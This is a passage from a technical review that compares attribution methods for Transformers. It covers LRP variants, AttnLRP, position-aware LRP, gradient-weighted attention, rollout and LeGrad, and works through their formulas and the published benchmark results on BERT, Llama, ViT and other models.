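In LayerNorm, they treat the standard deviation as a constant. What remains is the subtraction of the mean, which is linear. With $N$ elements in the vector, and $\delta_{ij}$ equal to 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise, the rule is

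$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i\,(\delta_{ij} - \tfrac{1}{N})}{\sum_k x_k\,(\delta_{kj} - \tfrac{1}{N})}\,R(y_j).$$

The constant standard deviation cancels from the fraction. The last row of the LayerNorm example uses this rule, and its total stays at 4.

With PyTorch's *detach* command, you don't have to program these formulas. The command makes PyTorch treat a number as a constant when it computes gradients. Ali and colleagues apply it to the attention weights in every head and the standard deviation in every LayerNorm, then run ordinary Gradient × Input. The network's predictions don't change, since detaching affects only the gradients.

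They checked conservation on two trained models, one for film reviews and one that recognizes handwritten digits cut into small regions. For each input, they compared the output with the sum of the scores. They found that the sums were close to the outputs with the two rules, and attributed the small losses to bias terms. With plain Gradient × Input on the digits, the sum was almost anticorrelated with the output, so the scores can't be read as shares of the prediction.

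The drawback of the corrected version is that it leaves the queries and keys out of the explanation everywhere in the network. It treats the attention weights as constants, and a constant can't receive relevance, so neither can anything that went into computing it. In the example with three tokens, *a* gets 2.4, *b* gets 0.2 and *c* gets nothing, even though *c* determined how the head divided its attention.

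### AttnLRP sends relevance through the softmax

Achtibat and colleagues object to that omission. Their method, AttnLRP, keeps the LayerNorm rule, which they derive in their own way, but adds two rules that change how relevance passes through attention.

The first concerns products. When two numbers are multiplied, each gets half of the relevance, and in a product of $N$ numbers each gets $1/N$. Achtibat and colleagues justify this with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Setting either factor to zero makes the product zero, so both get equal credit. Applied to $O = AV$, the rule gives half of the relevance to the values and half to the attention, which is why the earlier expression for $R^A$ has a factor of 2 in the denominator.

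The second rule takes the relevance of the attention weights back through the softmax to the matching scores:

$$R(s_{ij}) = s_{ij}\left(R^A_{ij} - A_{ij}\sum_k R^A_{ik}\right).$$

A matching score receives positive relevance if it is positive and its attention weight has more than its share of the row's relevance. The score's relevance then goes half to the query and half to the key.

In the example, the output's relevance of 2.6 splits into 1.3 for the values and 1.3 for the attention weights, of which *a*'s weight gets 1.2 and *b*'s gets 0.1. The softmax rule turns these into 0.33 and −0.11. Only 0.22 of the 1.3 has come through. Each of these two scores is then divided equally between *c* and the token it attends to. Here are the results of the three methods:

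| | Token *a* | Token *b* | Token *c* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 3.07 | −0.02 | 0.44 | 3.49 |
| Attention weights held constant | 2.40 | 0.20 | 0 | 2.60 |
| AttnLRP | 1.37 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 1.52 |

AttnLRP loses over two fifths of the relevance in this head, and the loss is intentional. A softmax produces equal positive weights even if all its inputs are zero. Achtibat and colleagues compare this to the bias term of a linear layer and let it absorb relevance in the same way. They still count the relevance as conserved because they treat a bias as an additional neuron, but the tokens' scores do not add up to the output.

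They also have a practical reason. If a matching score is exactly zero, the softmax still gives it a positive weight, and that weight may be relevant. A rule that conserves relevance within the softmax must then assign relevance to the zero score, and the basic LRP rule in the layer below divides by that score. Near-zero scores cause a similar problem. Such divisions produced the relevance values of $10^{15}$ in Llama 2 when the softmax passed its relevance on unchanged, as in Transformer attribution.

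Vision Transformers need another adjustment, because their gradients are noisier than those of language models. For ViT, Achtibat and colleagues replace the basic rule in the linear layers outside attention with the γ-rule, which multiplies each contribution that has the same sign as the neuron by $1 + \gamma$. For the neuron with contributions of 6 and −2 and a relevance of 10, $\gamma = 1$ changes the scores from 15 and −5 to 12 and −2. A very large $\gamma$ gives 10 and 0, as in the positive-only rule of Chefer and colleagues. The best $\gamma$ depends on the model and the dataset, so the user has to tune it.

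### AttnLRP as a modified gradient

AttnLRP came with software that replaces the gradient computation of every layer with an LRP rule. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) prove in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that this is unnecessary. They rewrite a layer to keep its output the same but change its gradient so that Gradient × Input gives the LRP score.

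For a product $z = ab$, they write

$$\hat z = \tfrac{1}{2}ab + \left[\tfrac{1}{2}ab\right]_{\text{constant}}.$$

The two halves add up to $ab$, so the network's output is unchanged. Only the first half has a gradient, so the gradient with respect to $a$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}b$ times the gradient arriving at the product. Multiplying this by $a$ gives half the product's relevance, as AttnLRP requires.

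The softmax needs no rewriting. Computing Gradient × Input for a softmax from its ordinary derivatives gives exactly the AttnLRP rule. The rule that separates AttnLRP from the method of Ali and colleagues is therefore a plain gradient.

Gradient × Input does need a change at activation functions such as GELU to match LRP. These functions have one input and one output, so LRP passes relevance through them unchanged, while Gradient × Input alters it. For an input of 1, GELU outputs 0.84 with a slope of 1.08, so the relevance grows by 29%. For an input of −1, the relevance changes sign and shrinks by about half. Arras and colleagues correct this by writing the function as $z\cdot[g(z)/z]_{\text{constant}}$. They note that early LRP code for Transformers, including that of Ali and colleagues, used the plain gradient instead.

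Even a rule that ignores negative contributions fits into the scheme. Arras and colleagues multiply the sum of a neuron's positive contributions by a constant that restores the true output. The gradient then flows only through the positive part. The methods for language models compare as follows:

| Part of the network | Gradient × Input | Ali and colleagues | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | Basic LRP rule | Same | Same |
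| Attention weights times values | Full relevance to both | All to the values | Half to each |
| Softmax | Plain gradient | Blocked | Plain gradient |
| LayerNorm | Plain gradient | Constant standard deviation | Constant standard deviation |
| Activation function | Plain gradient | Plain gradient at first, later unaltered | Relevance unaltered |

So LRP in its current form is a gradient of a slightly different function, which matches the network's output on the given input but responds differently to changes. Ali and colleagues criticize plain gradients for describing the network only locally, but their corrected version of LRP is local too, since it holds the attention weights and standard deviations fixed at their values for one particular input. Plain gradients at least describe how the actual network responds to small changes. LRP doesn't, but its scores are easier to read as contributions.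 We can't tell from the rules alone whether that makes LRP the better choice.

### Should relevance pass through the softmax?

The two LRP methods handle attention weights differently. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares them with leave-one-out scores, which are found by removing one token at a time and recording how much the class score falls. This is slow because the network has to run once for every token, but it needs no rules about layers.

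They masked each token in turn in BERT classifiers for two sets of film reviews, SST and IMDB, and computed the correlation between the leave-one-out scores and each attribution:

| Method | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Attention weights held constant | 0.52 | 0.26 |

Blocking the softmax more than doubled the correlation on the short SST sentences but made practically no difference on the longer IMDB reviews. You et al. suggest that words in long reviews give the network more overlapping information. When they blocked the softmax in only some of the 12 layers, the middle and later layers mattered most. On SST, the effect of blocking it in a single layer peaked around layers 6 and 10.

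They offer two explanations. First, if all the matching scores are about equal, the softmax spreads attention evenly by default, and LRP may spread relevance evenly across the tokens even though none of them is relevant. Second, a gradient describes the effect of small changes, but deleting a token is a large change. If several matching scores are large and similar, the gradient may not predict what happens when one of them is removed.

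Still, the experiment doesn't quite isolate the effect of the softmax, because AttnLRP also gives the values only half of the relevance, while the other method gives them all of it. In a network with skip connections, halving the share that goes through attention changes the balance between a token's own contribution and those of other tokens. You et al. acknowledge that the comparison includes both differences. One could separate their effects by giving the values the full relevance and sending none, half or all of that amount through the softmax as well.

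Leave-one-out is also a doubtful standard. If either of two words is enough for the classifier, removing one changes nothing, so both score zero. In their perturbation tests, You and colleagues ranked tokens by leave-one-out and removed them one after another. This ranking separated relevant from irrelevant words less well than either LRP method did, and on IMDB less than half as well. So a method may agree more closely with leave-one-out without giving a better ranking.

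In the example with tokens *a*, *b* and *c*, blocking the softmax does worse. Masking *b* leaves all the attention on *a* and raises the output from 2.6 to 3, so the leave-one-out score of *b* is −0.4. Blocking the softmax holds the attention weights constant, which gives *b* a positive score of 0.2 by ignoring the attention that *b* took from *a*. AttnLRP lowers this to 0.04. The route through the softmax carries information in a head like this one, but in BERT the rule for that route apparently adds more error than information. The result may not carry over to other models. Arras and colleagues, who scored the methods against the grammatical subject of a sentence, found AttnLRP ahead on BERT and Llama 3 and behind on GPT-2. Achtibat and colleagues themselves recommend skipping the softmax in standard Vision Transformers if speed matters, because the difference there is minimal.

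### A problem with the order of multiplication

You and colleagues found a second fault in AttnLRP, which concerns the equal split. Suppose a network computes $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$ and this output has a relevance of 24. If it multiplies 2 by 3 first, the 4 gets half of the relevance, and the other two numbers share the remaining 12:

| | Score of 2 | Score of 3 | Score of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
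| (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Gradient × Input, in either order | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Leave-one-out, in either order | 24 | 24 | 24 |

The two networks give the same output for every input, but AttnLRP explains them differently. Gradient × Input does not depend on the order of multiplication, and it matches leave-one-out, but its scores add up to 72 instead of 24. AttnLRP's scores add up to the right total, but they depend on how the program is written. If AttnLRP treated the whole calculation as a single product of three numbers, its rule would give 8 to each and avoid both problems. You et al. suggest something similar for attention, which is to treat larger blocks as one step.

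To see whether this matters in a trained network, they removed the softmax from a small attention model for handwritten digits. Without a softmax, the model can multiply queries, keys and values in either order and compute the same function. With the same weights, the AttnLRP scores from the two orders had a correlation of 0.79. A method that depends only on the function would give a correlation of 1. Neither set of scores correlated much with the leave-one-out scores (0.07 and −0.07).

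However, a method that doesn't depend on the order can still explain predictions poorly. Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient as the input changes from blank to actual, gave identical scores for both orders but had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out. A normal Transformer also has a softmax between the two multiplications, which prevents switching their order. The result shows a weakness in the rule, but not how much harm it does in practice.

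### Do positions need relevance?

Without positional encodings, which are numbers that mark each token's place, a Transformer couldn't distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". Bakish and colleagues argue that earlier LRP methods lose some relevance because they assign none to these encodings.

In BERT and ViT, the network adds a position vector $P_i$ to each token's embedding $E_i$, the vector that represents the word or patch itself. The basic LRP rule can divide the relevance of the sum $z_i$ between them:

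$$R(P_i) = P_i\,\frac{R(z_i)}{P_i + E_i + \varepsilon}.$$

If one element of the embedding is 3, the matching element of the position vector is 1, and their sum has a relevance of 8, the embedding gets 6 and the position gets 2. Reporting only the 6 leaves out a quarter of the relevance. Bakish and colleagues state as a lemma that conservation fails if one disregards the relevance of positions.

Where an earlier method stops determines whether it disregards the positional part. In their conservation test, Ali and colleagues used the sum of embedding and position as the input, so the token's score was the full 8, which included the positional part but didn't show it separately.

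The argument has more force for rotary encodings, which Llama and many other language models use. These models add nothing to the embedding. In each layer, they rotate every query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, so the position enters only through the attention weights. For this case, Bakish and colleagues give each position a separate store of relevance in every layer $k$, and fill it with half the relevance of the rotated query and half that of the rotated key:

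$$R(P_{i,k}) = \tfrac{1}{2}R(\tilde Q_i) + \tfrac{1}{2}R(\tilde K_i).$$

This rule works only if relevance reaches the queries and keys. A method that holds the attention weights constant sends no relevance there, so it cannot explain rotary positions. If You and colleagues are right that relevance should not pass through the softmax, position-aware LRP for Llama has no relevance to assign to those positions.

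The method's final step also conflicts with its own argument. The rules conserve relevance as they pass it down through the layers. But to get one score per token, Bakish and colleagues add up only the positive parts of the relevance of its embedding and of its positions in all layers, so the scores that the user sees no longer sum to the output. Chefer and Wolf, two of the paper's four authors, had dropped negative values in the same way in both of their 2021 methods.

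### What conservation proves against gradient-weighted attention

Ali and colleagues also ran their conservation test on gradient-weighted attention, which failed. It was bound to fail because its scores are never negative, while a class score can be, and its formula doesn't tie their sum to the output. Chefer and colleagues never claimed that it did. If a user wants to say that a word accounts for a third of the prediction, this is a good reason to use another method. The failure matters little for ranking tokens, since the AUC depends only on the order of the scores.

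The more serious part of the argument concerns conservation inside the network, since errors there can change the order. But in the attention head, gradient-weighted attention already does what Ali and colleagues recommend. It multiplies each attention weight by the gradient with respect to that weight and never differentiates through that head's softmax. Written out with the chain rule, an entry before the clamp is

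$$A_{ij}\nabla A_{ij} = \sum_p A_{ij}V_{jp}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial O_{ip}},$$

and this is exactly the relevance that their rule for attention heads sends from token $i$ to the value of token $j$, if both methods start from the same gradient at the head's output. In the example, gradient-weighted attention gives *a* 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 and *b* 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, the same as the method with constant attention weights. The covariance term is absent from both.

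However, the two methods start from different gradients unless only linear layers lie above the head. Gradient-weighted attention uses the plain gradient, which has already passed through the LayerNorms and softmaxes of the layers above, so the criticism does apply here. In the LayerNorm example, the gradient for element 3 was 0.5, but it was −0.5 with the standard deviation held constant. If a token's value vector adds only to that element, then with the plain gradient, attention to that token counts as support for the class. The corrected gradient is negative, so the clamp would remove the entry.

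This suggests an easily built hybrid that detaches the attention weights and standard deviations as Ali and colleagues do, computes $\nabla A$ from the corrected gradient, and leaves the rest of gradient-weighted attention unchanged. If the hybrid ranked tokens as well as full LRP, the corrections would explain full LRP's advantage, and the attention maps could stay. If it did no better than uncorrected gradient-weighted attention, the advantage would have to come from elsewhere, such as the negative evidence that the clamp discards or the feed-forward blocks that rollout leaves out. Ali and colleagues tested their two corrections separately and together, but only within Gradient × Input.

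## Does relevance propagation through the whole network beat gradient-weighted attention?

Full LRP has beaten gradient-weighted attention in most of the published tests that include both, but its lead varies widely between models, and one version of full LRP loses on some models. When Chefer and colleagues dropped LRP in 2021, only the weighting of the heads changed on models such as ViT. The later tests compare two complete methods that differ at almost every step. Gradient-weighted attention multiplies the attention maps of successive layers (rollout), uses the plain gradient and never gives a token a negative score. Full LRP doesn't use rollout, corrects the gradient in certain layers and keeps evidence against the class. Any of these differences could explain a win for full LRP.

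### Nine datasets in 2022

Ali and colleagues had ties to both methods. Müller and Montavon helped invent LRP in 2015, and Wolf helped develop gradient-weighted attention. Seven of the study's nine datasets are text: film reviews (SST-2 and IMDB), tweets labeled for emotion, hate or sentiment, and lines of dialogue labeled for emotion (Semaine) or sentiment (Meld-S). The other two are graphs, for which the team trained a two-layer Transformer called Graphormer. In MNIST superpixels, the nodes of each graph are small regions of a handwritten digit. In BACE, each graph is a molecule, and the model predicts whether the molecule blocks a certain enzyme.

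Their activation test starts from an empty graph, or from a text in which an unknown-word marker replaces every word. It then puts the tokens back from the most relevant down. With a good attribution, the probability of the correct class rises quickly. The score is the area under the curve of that probability, so higher is better:

| Dataset | Random order | Gradient-weighted attention | Gradient × Input | Full LRP |
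|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.673 | 0.872 | 0.920 | 0.939 |
| SST-2 | 0.664 | 0.821 | 0.847 | 0.908 |
| Tweets, emotion | 0.516 | 0.675 | 0.652 | 0.750 |
| Tweets, hate | 0.640 | 0.762 | 0.772 | 0.838 |
| Tweets, sentiment | 0.484 | 0.611 | 0.651 | 0.713 |
| Meld-S | 0.460 | 0.548 | 0.591 | 0.635 |
| Semaine | 0.432 | 0.532 | 0.529 | 0.606 |
| BACE | 0.624 | 0.675 | 0.646 | 0.707 |
| MNIST superpixels | 0.324 | 0.426 | 0.942 | 0.948 |

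Full LRP beats gradient-weighted attention on all nine datasets, by 0.522 on MNIST superpixels and by 0.032 to 0.102 on the others. But plain Gradient × Input, which uses neither attention maps nor LRP corrections, also beats gradient-weighted attention on six of them. On IMDB, Gradient × Input leads by 0.048 and full LRP by 0.067, so the corrections add only 0.019. On the other three datasets (the emotion tweets, Semaine and BACE), Gradient × Input does worse than gradient-weighted attention, so full LRP's entire lead comes from the corrections.

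Ali and colleagues also tested their two corrections separately. Holding the standard deviation in LayerNorm constant improved Gradient × Input on all nine datasets, by up to 0.083, and this correction alone beat gradient-weighted attention on all of them. Holding the attention weights constant had a much smaller effect, changing the scores by between −0.009 and 0.025 on its own and adding at most 0.015 on top of the LayerNorm correction.

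The correction that helps most is therefore one that gradient-weighted attention lacks but could adopt without giving up its attention maps.

The MNIST result is a special case. Gradient-weighted attention scored only 0.102 above a random order, and rollout only 0.034, while the raw attention map of the last layer reached 0.862. The first two methods multiply the maps of both layers, while the cruder third method ignores the first layer, so multiplying the maps seems to cause the failure in this model. Gradient × Input avoids this problem without LRP and comes within 0.006 of full LRP.

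The activation test is a form of negative perturbation, because putting tokens back from most to least relevant produces the same partly blank inputs as removing them from least to most relevant, in reverse order. A second test, called pruning, also removes the least relevant tokens first, but it ranks them by the absolute size of their scores and measures the squared change in the model's output. Full LRP had the smallest change on all nine datasets. On IMDB it scored 0.65 against 1.63 for gradient-weighted attention, but on BACE the scores were close, at 1.61 and 1.66. Neither test removes the most relevant tokens first, so the comparison contains no positive perturbation.

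Pruning also puts gradient-weighted attention at a disadvantage. If a review calls a film superb but its ending dull, "dull" counts against the label "positive". A method with signed scores can give the word a large negative score, so pruning removes it late. The clamp in gradient-weighted attention can reduce its score to nearly zero, so pruning removes it early and the output changes. Plain rollout ignores whether a word supports or opposes the label, so it can still rank "dull" high. This may be why rollout beat gradient-weighted attention on three of the nine datasets in this test, including IMDB, where it scored 1.04.

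None of these methods needs tuning, and Ali and colleagues describe none, so tuning gave no method an advantage. They report no error bars. Their film-review classifiers, which used word embeddings from a pre-trained BERT, reached 81.3% accuracy on SST-2 and 88.1% on IMDB. They did not test Transformer attribution, so we can't tell whether weighting the heads with relevance would have narrowed the gap.

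### AttnLRP on larger models

In 2024, Achtibat and colleagues at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute tested much larger models. The group includes Samek, another of the inventors of LRP. They tested ViT-B on 3,200 ImageNet photographs, and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on film reviews and on predicting the next word in Wikipedia articles.

For each method they ran negative and positive perturbation, tracked the model's output score instead of its accuracy, and subtracted the positive area from the negative one. A higher difference is better, and a random order gives about zero. The output scores of different models and tasks have different ranges, so only numbers in the same column are comparable:

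| Method | ViT-B, ImageNet | Llama 2, IMDB | Llama 2, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Attention rollout | 1.31 | −0.64 | −3.49 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| LRP of Ali and colleagues | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| The same with the γ-rule | 6.06 | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

AttnLRP has the best result in each column. Its score is 2.4 times that of gradient-weighted attention on ViT-B, 55% higher on IMDB and 12% higher on Wikipedia. The standard errors are at most 0.05 in the first two columns and 0.15 in the third. Gradient weighting also makes a large difference to rollout. Without gradient weighting, rollout does worse than a random order on both language tasks.

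The LRP of Ali and colleagues won on all nine datasets in 2022 but doesn't win here. It is about level with gradient-weighted attention on ViT-B, slightly ahead on IMDB and clearly behind on Wikipedia. Gradient × Input, which beat gradient-weighted attention on most datasets in 2022, falls even further and is hardly better than chance on Llama 2. Achtibat and colleagues blame the gradients, which get noisier as networks get deeper. If they are right, the strong 2022 results for Gradient × Input may be weak evidence about deep networks, at least those from a two-layer Graphormer.

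### How much of the ViT result comes from tuning?

On ViT-B, nearly all of AttnLRP's lead comes from the γ-rule, which reduces noise by giving extra weight to contributions that have the same sign as the neuron. Adding this rule to the LRP of Ali and colleagues raises the score from 2.53 to 6.06. AttnLRP's new attention rules then add only 0.13.

Achtibat and colleagues tuned their method on the same kind of perturbation test that the table reports. They tried four LRP rules on different types of layer and kept the combination that did best. It used a γ of 0.25 for convolutions and 0.05 for linear layers outside attention, and no γ-rule in the attention module.

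Achtibat and colleagues also tuned some of the baselines, which most such studies don't do. For rollout and gradient-weighted attention, they searched for the best threshold above which to discard unusually large values. This search was much narrower than the one for LRP, which found a way to suppress noise throughout the network, and it left the gradient as noisy as before. A closer match would compute the gradient of each attention weight with the γ-rule in place and then apply gradient-weighted attention as usual, but they report no such version.

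On larger Vision Transformers, full LRP does not depend so heavily on tuning:

| Method | ViT-L, 16-pixel patches | ViT-L, 32-pixel patches |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 2.86 | 2.69 |
| LRP of Ali and colleagues | 4.96 | 4.07 |
| The same with the γ-rule | 6.97 | 5.99 |
| AttnLRP | 7.17 | 6.06 |

Here even the version without the γ-rule beats gradient-weighted attention by a wide margin. It's not clear why it does so much better on ViT-L than on ViT-B.

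Full LRP has another advantage in these image tests. It scores every pixel, and Achtibat and colleagues removed pixels in the order of those scores. Gradient-weighted attention gives one score to a whole patch, which in ViT-B covers 256 pixels, so it cannot pick out the few that matter most. This should help LRP mainly when the most relevant pixels go first. The separate areas for ViT-B fit that expectation. In positive perturbation, where low is good, AttnLRP scored 1.48 and gradient-weighted attention 4.01. In negative perturbation, the scores were 7.67 and 6.22, a smaller gap. (The two areas for gradient-weighted attention differ by 2.21 and not by the 2.60 in the results table, so one of the printed numbers must be wrong, but the gap is larger in positive perturbation whichever it is.)

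### Where AttnLRP gains its lead on language models

Achtibat and colleagues also used SQuAD v2, a set of questions about short passages in which people have marked the answers. They measured how often the top-scoring token lay inside the marked answer. One of the models was Mixtral 8x7b, in which a routing layer sends each token to only some of the "expert" feed-forward blocks. One question was which country Normandy is in, and Mixtral output "France". AttnLRP gave the highest score to "France" in the passage, while the LRP of Ali and colleagues gave it to "Normandy".

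To find out where the improvement came from, they started from the older rules and replaced them with AttnLRP's rules in one part of the network after another. Here are the results next to those for gradient-weighted attention:

| Rules | Llama 2, IMDB | Llama 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, SQuAD v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP of Ali and colleagues | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 |
| AttnLRP rules in attention | 2.09 | 9.49 | 0.70 |
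| Also in feed-forward blocks | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.78 |
| Also in the routing layer | – | – | 0.96 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 |

On Wikipedia, LRP beats gradient-weighted attention only when it uses new rules for both attention and the feed-forward blocks. In Llama and Mixtral, these blocks multiply two vectors. The older version of LRP treats one vector as a constant, whereas AttnLRP gives half of the relevance to each. To beat gradient-weighted attention on Mixtral, LRP also needs a new rule for the routing layer.

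Propagating relevance through the whole network requires a suitable rule for every kind of layer, and a single poor rule can make the final scores worse than those of a method that has no rule for that layer. Gradient-weighted attention gets its gradient from ordinary differentiation, which works for any of these layers without further choices. That may be why it performs so well on Mixtral.

On Flan-T5-XL, an encoder-decoder model, AttnLRP and gradient-weighted attention both found the answer in 94% of cases. But AttnLRP's positive scores overlapped more with the marked answer, with an intersection over union of 0.84 on Flan-T5-XL and 0.72 on Mixtral, compared with 0.53 and 0.40 for gradient-weighted attention. Gradient-weighted attention thus finds the right token about as often but also gives positive scores to many other words. It has no negative scores, so it can't mark those words as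 irrelevant or misleading.

This test assumes that the model relies only on the marked words. Achtibat and colleagues admit that this isn't quite true but consider it good enough to identify a trend. They left out Transformer attribution because its LRP rules had produced unstable values in preliminary experiments. They also left it out for ViT, although Chefer and colleagues had used it on ViT-Base with good results.

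### Finding the subject of a verb

In 2025, Arras and colleagues, also at the Fraunhofer institute, built a larger test with annotated answers, based on subject-verb agreement. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb is plural because its subject is "keys", so a model that scores "are" higher than "is" should have relied on "keys". They collected about 29,000 natural sentences, used a grammar parser to find the subject of each verb, and applied explanation methods to the difference between the model's scores for the singular and plural forms. They counted only sentences for which the model scored the correct form higher.

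The table gives the share of sentences in which the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens. A random ranking gets 8% on BERT, 28% on GPT-2 and 24% on Llama 3.2. "Gradient size" is the overall size of each token's gradient, ignoring sign and not multiplied by the input.

| Method | BERT base | BERT large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
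| Gradient × Input | 29.2% | 21.2% | 26.2% | 32.1% | 36.5% | 37.7% |
| Gradient size | 77.5% | 55.5% | 59.2% | 57.9% | 28.3% | 27.5% |
| LRP with constant attention weights | 68.8% | 56.0% | 73.8% | 82.3% | 69.0% | 74.7% |
| AttnLRP | 77.5% | 64.1% | 70.5% | 77.9% | 88.4% | 88.5% |
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 86.7% | 88.5% | 69.0% | 61.4% |

The difference between Gradient × Input and the two forms of LRP is large on every model. Both forms of LRP are Gradient × Input with corrections, so this is good evidence that the corrections matter. It doesn't show that LRP is always the best choice, because on BERT base the plain gradient size ties with AttnLRP and ranks the subject slightly higher on average.

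ALTI-Logit is the best method on GPT-2. It holds the attention weights and standard deviations constant, as Ali and colleagues do, and uses them to calculate how much each token contributes to every other token in a layer. It then multiplies the resulting tables across the layers, as rollout does. It doesn't trace the contributions of feed-forward blocks back to the input. So a method structured like rollout can beat full LRP if it multiplies contributions instead of attention weights. On Llama 3.2, however, ALTI-Logit falls well behind AttnLRP, and Arras and colleagues could not explain why the order changes between model families.

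This benchmark doesn't include gradient-weighted attention. Arras and colleagues left out attention-based methods because earlier studies, including those by Ali and colleagues and Achtibat and colleagues, had found them inferior. The benchmark therefore can't be used to test that finding independently. Adding attention-based methods would be fairly easy, since the dataset and scoring already exist.

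They also excluded methods with settings to tune, such as Integrated Gradients, arguing that a user who does not know the right answer cannot choose the settings. This is reasonable, but it would also exclude AttnLRP with the γ-rule, the version that did so well on Vision Transformers.

Annotated answers can contain mistakes, too. In an earlier benchmark of this kind, the annotations marked the first subject in the sentence, even when it belonged to another verb. ALTI-Logit's average reciprocal rank on GPT-2 small was about 0.60 with those annotations and 0.81 after Arras and colleagues corrected them. An error that large could easily change which of two methods scores higher.

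### The gains of position-aware LRP

Bakish and colleagues, including Chefer and Wolf, compared their position-aware LRP with AttnLRP in 2025. They describe LRP-based methods as the state of the art, a change from Chefer and Wolf's view in 2021. But their main results do not include gradient-weighted attention, which Chefer and Wolf had helped to invent, so those results do not show whether position-aware LRP outperforms it.

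For language models, they used tests like those of Ali and colleagues. The following table shows the squared error as tokens are put back into a blank text, so lower is better. "Positions only" uses just the relevance of the positional encodings, not that of the word embeddings. The first three models classify IMDB reviews.

| Model and task | AttnLRP | Positions only | Position-aware LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
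| Llama 2 7B | 7.629 | 6.792 | 6.521 |
| Llama 2 7B, quantized | 11.348 | 10.730 | 10.137 |
| Tiny-LLaMA | 8.065 | 3.918 | 4.915 |
| Llama 3 8B, multiple-choice questions | 66.399 | 61.014 | 61.285 |
| Llama 3 8B, next word | 41.704 | 40.538 | 40.474 |

Position-aware LRP beats AttnLRP in every row, by between 3% and 39%. The 51.41% improvement that Bakish and colleagues claim on Tiny-LLaMA is for the positions-only version. Their statement that their method is better on all measures is not quite right, because when they removed tokens from Tiny-LLaMA instead of adding them, the method's squared error was 4.082, slightly worse than AttnLRP's 4.030. The gains are much smaller on their other measure, the area under the activation curve, which rose from 0.779 to 0.796 on Llama 2 and from 0.559 to 0.562 for next-word prediction on Llama 3.

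Positions alone explain a film review surprisingly well, given that its sentiment depends mostly on the words. This is probably because of how the method defines positional relevance. In models with rotary encodings, a position gets its relevance from the token's query and key, which also depend on the contents of the token's vector. The positional scores therefore measure how much the token's part in attention mattered in each layer, not just its place in the text.

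An ablation supports this reading. Bakish and colleagues' method stores each layer's contributions separately and keeps only the positive ones. Without this step, it did worse than AttnLRP on three of the four measures for Llama 2. Assigning relevance to positions was therefore not enough by itself, and the benefit depended on collecting positive evidence in every layer. Gradient-weighted attention also does this, although it then combines the layers by rollout. Testing a version of AttnLRP that collected positive relevance in the same way, but without any positional rule, would make the comparison clearer.

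Results on DeiT Vision Transformers were mixed. Position-aware LRP improved negative perturbation by an average of 3.97 points for the predicted class, but it did worse than AttnLRP on positive perturbation in three of six cases. Achtibat and colleagues had warned that other Vision Transformers may need a different γ, and the main text on position-aware LRP does not explain how γ was chosen for DeiT.

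### Better results from gradients without LRP

Studies so far suggest that full LRP outperforms gradient-weighted attention on many models. But researchers have also improved on gradient-weighted attention without LRP. *LeGrad* (ICCV 2025) uses only the gradient, without relevance scores or attention weights.

At each layer $l$, the method applies the model's classifier to the tokens as they stand after that layer. This gives a provisional class score $s_l$. It then takes the gradient of that score with respect to the layer's own attention map, sets negative entries to zero and averages over the $L$ layers:

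$$E = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(\frac{\partial s_l}{\partial A_l}\right)^+.$$

The gradient for a layer does not pass back through the layers above it, so it avoids much of the noise that builds up during backpropagation. The method also avoids multiplication across layers.

The supplement of *LeGrad* repeats the perturbation test of 2021 on a ViT-B trained on ImageNet, with both methods of Chefer and colleagues:

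| Method | Negative AUC, predicted class (high is good) | Positive AUC, predicted class (low is good) | Negative AUC, true class | Positive AUC, true class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 53.10 | 20.06 | 53.10 | 20.06 |
| Transformer attribution | 54.19 | 17.01 | 55.09 | 16.36 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 54.68 | 17.30 | 55.70 | 16.75 |
| *LeGrad* | 54.72 | 15.20 | 56.43 | 14.13 |

The numbers for the two older methods are very close to the originals but not identical, which suggests that another team reran the test. Removing LRP from head weighting again changes little, improving negative perturbation by 0.49 to 0.61 points and worsening positive perturbation by 0.29 to 0.39. For the true class in positive perturbation, the worsening is only about half as large as in the original test. This is a useful check of the calculation, but it covers the same kind of network and the same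 photographs.

The new method improves on gradient-weighted attention by 2.10 and 2.62 points in positive perturbation, far more than LRP did in 2021. It gains 0.73 points in negative perturbation for the true class and almost nothing for the predicted class.

Leaving out the attention weights may help because many Vision Transformers have a few background patches that receive heavy attention but contribute little to the prediction. Suppose such a patch has an attention weight of 0.5 and a gradient of 0.02, while a patch on the object has a weight of 0.005 and a gradient of 0.5. Gradient-weighted attention gives the background patch 0.010 and the object patch 0.0025, so it ranks the background first, even though the object has the larger gradient. In a test of how well each method located named objects using SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, *LeGrad* scored 25.40 and gradient-weighted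 attention scored 1.94.

The team also tested the clamp, which Achtibat and colleagues criticize for discarding evidence against the class. On a larger Vision Transformer, they kept the negative gradients instead of setting them to zero. Both scores got worse, with negative AUC falling from 54.48 to 52.01 and positive AUC rising from 15.23 to 16.80. Keeping only part of the negative signal worsened the results in proportion. Discarding negative evidence therefore ranks the patches better in this method, though it may still be wrong in principle.

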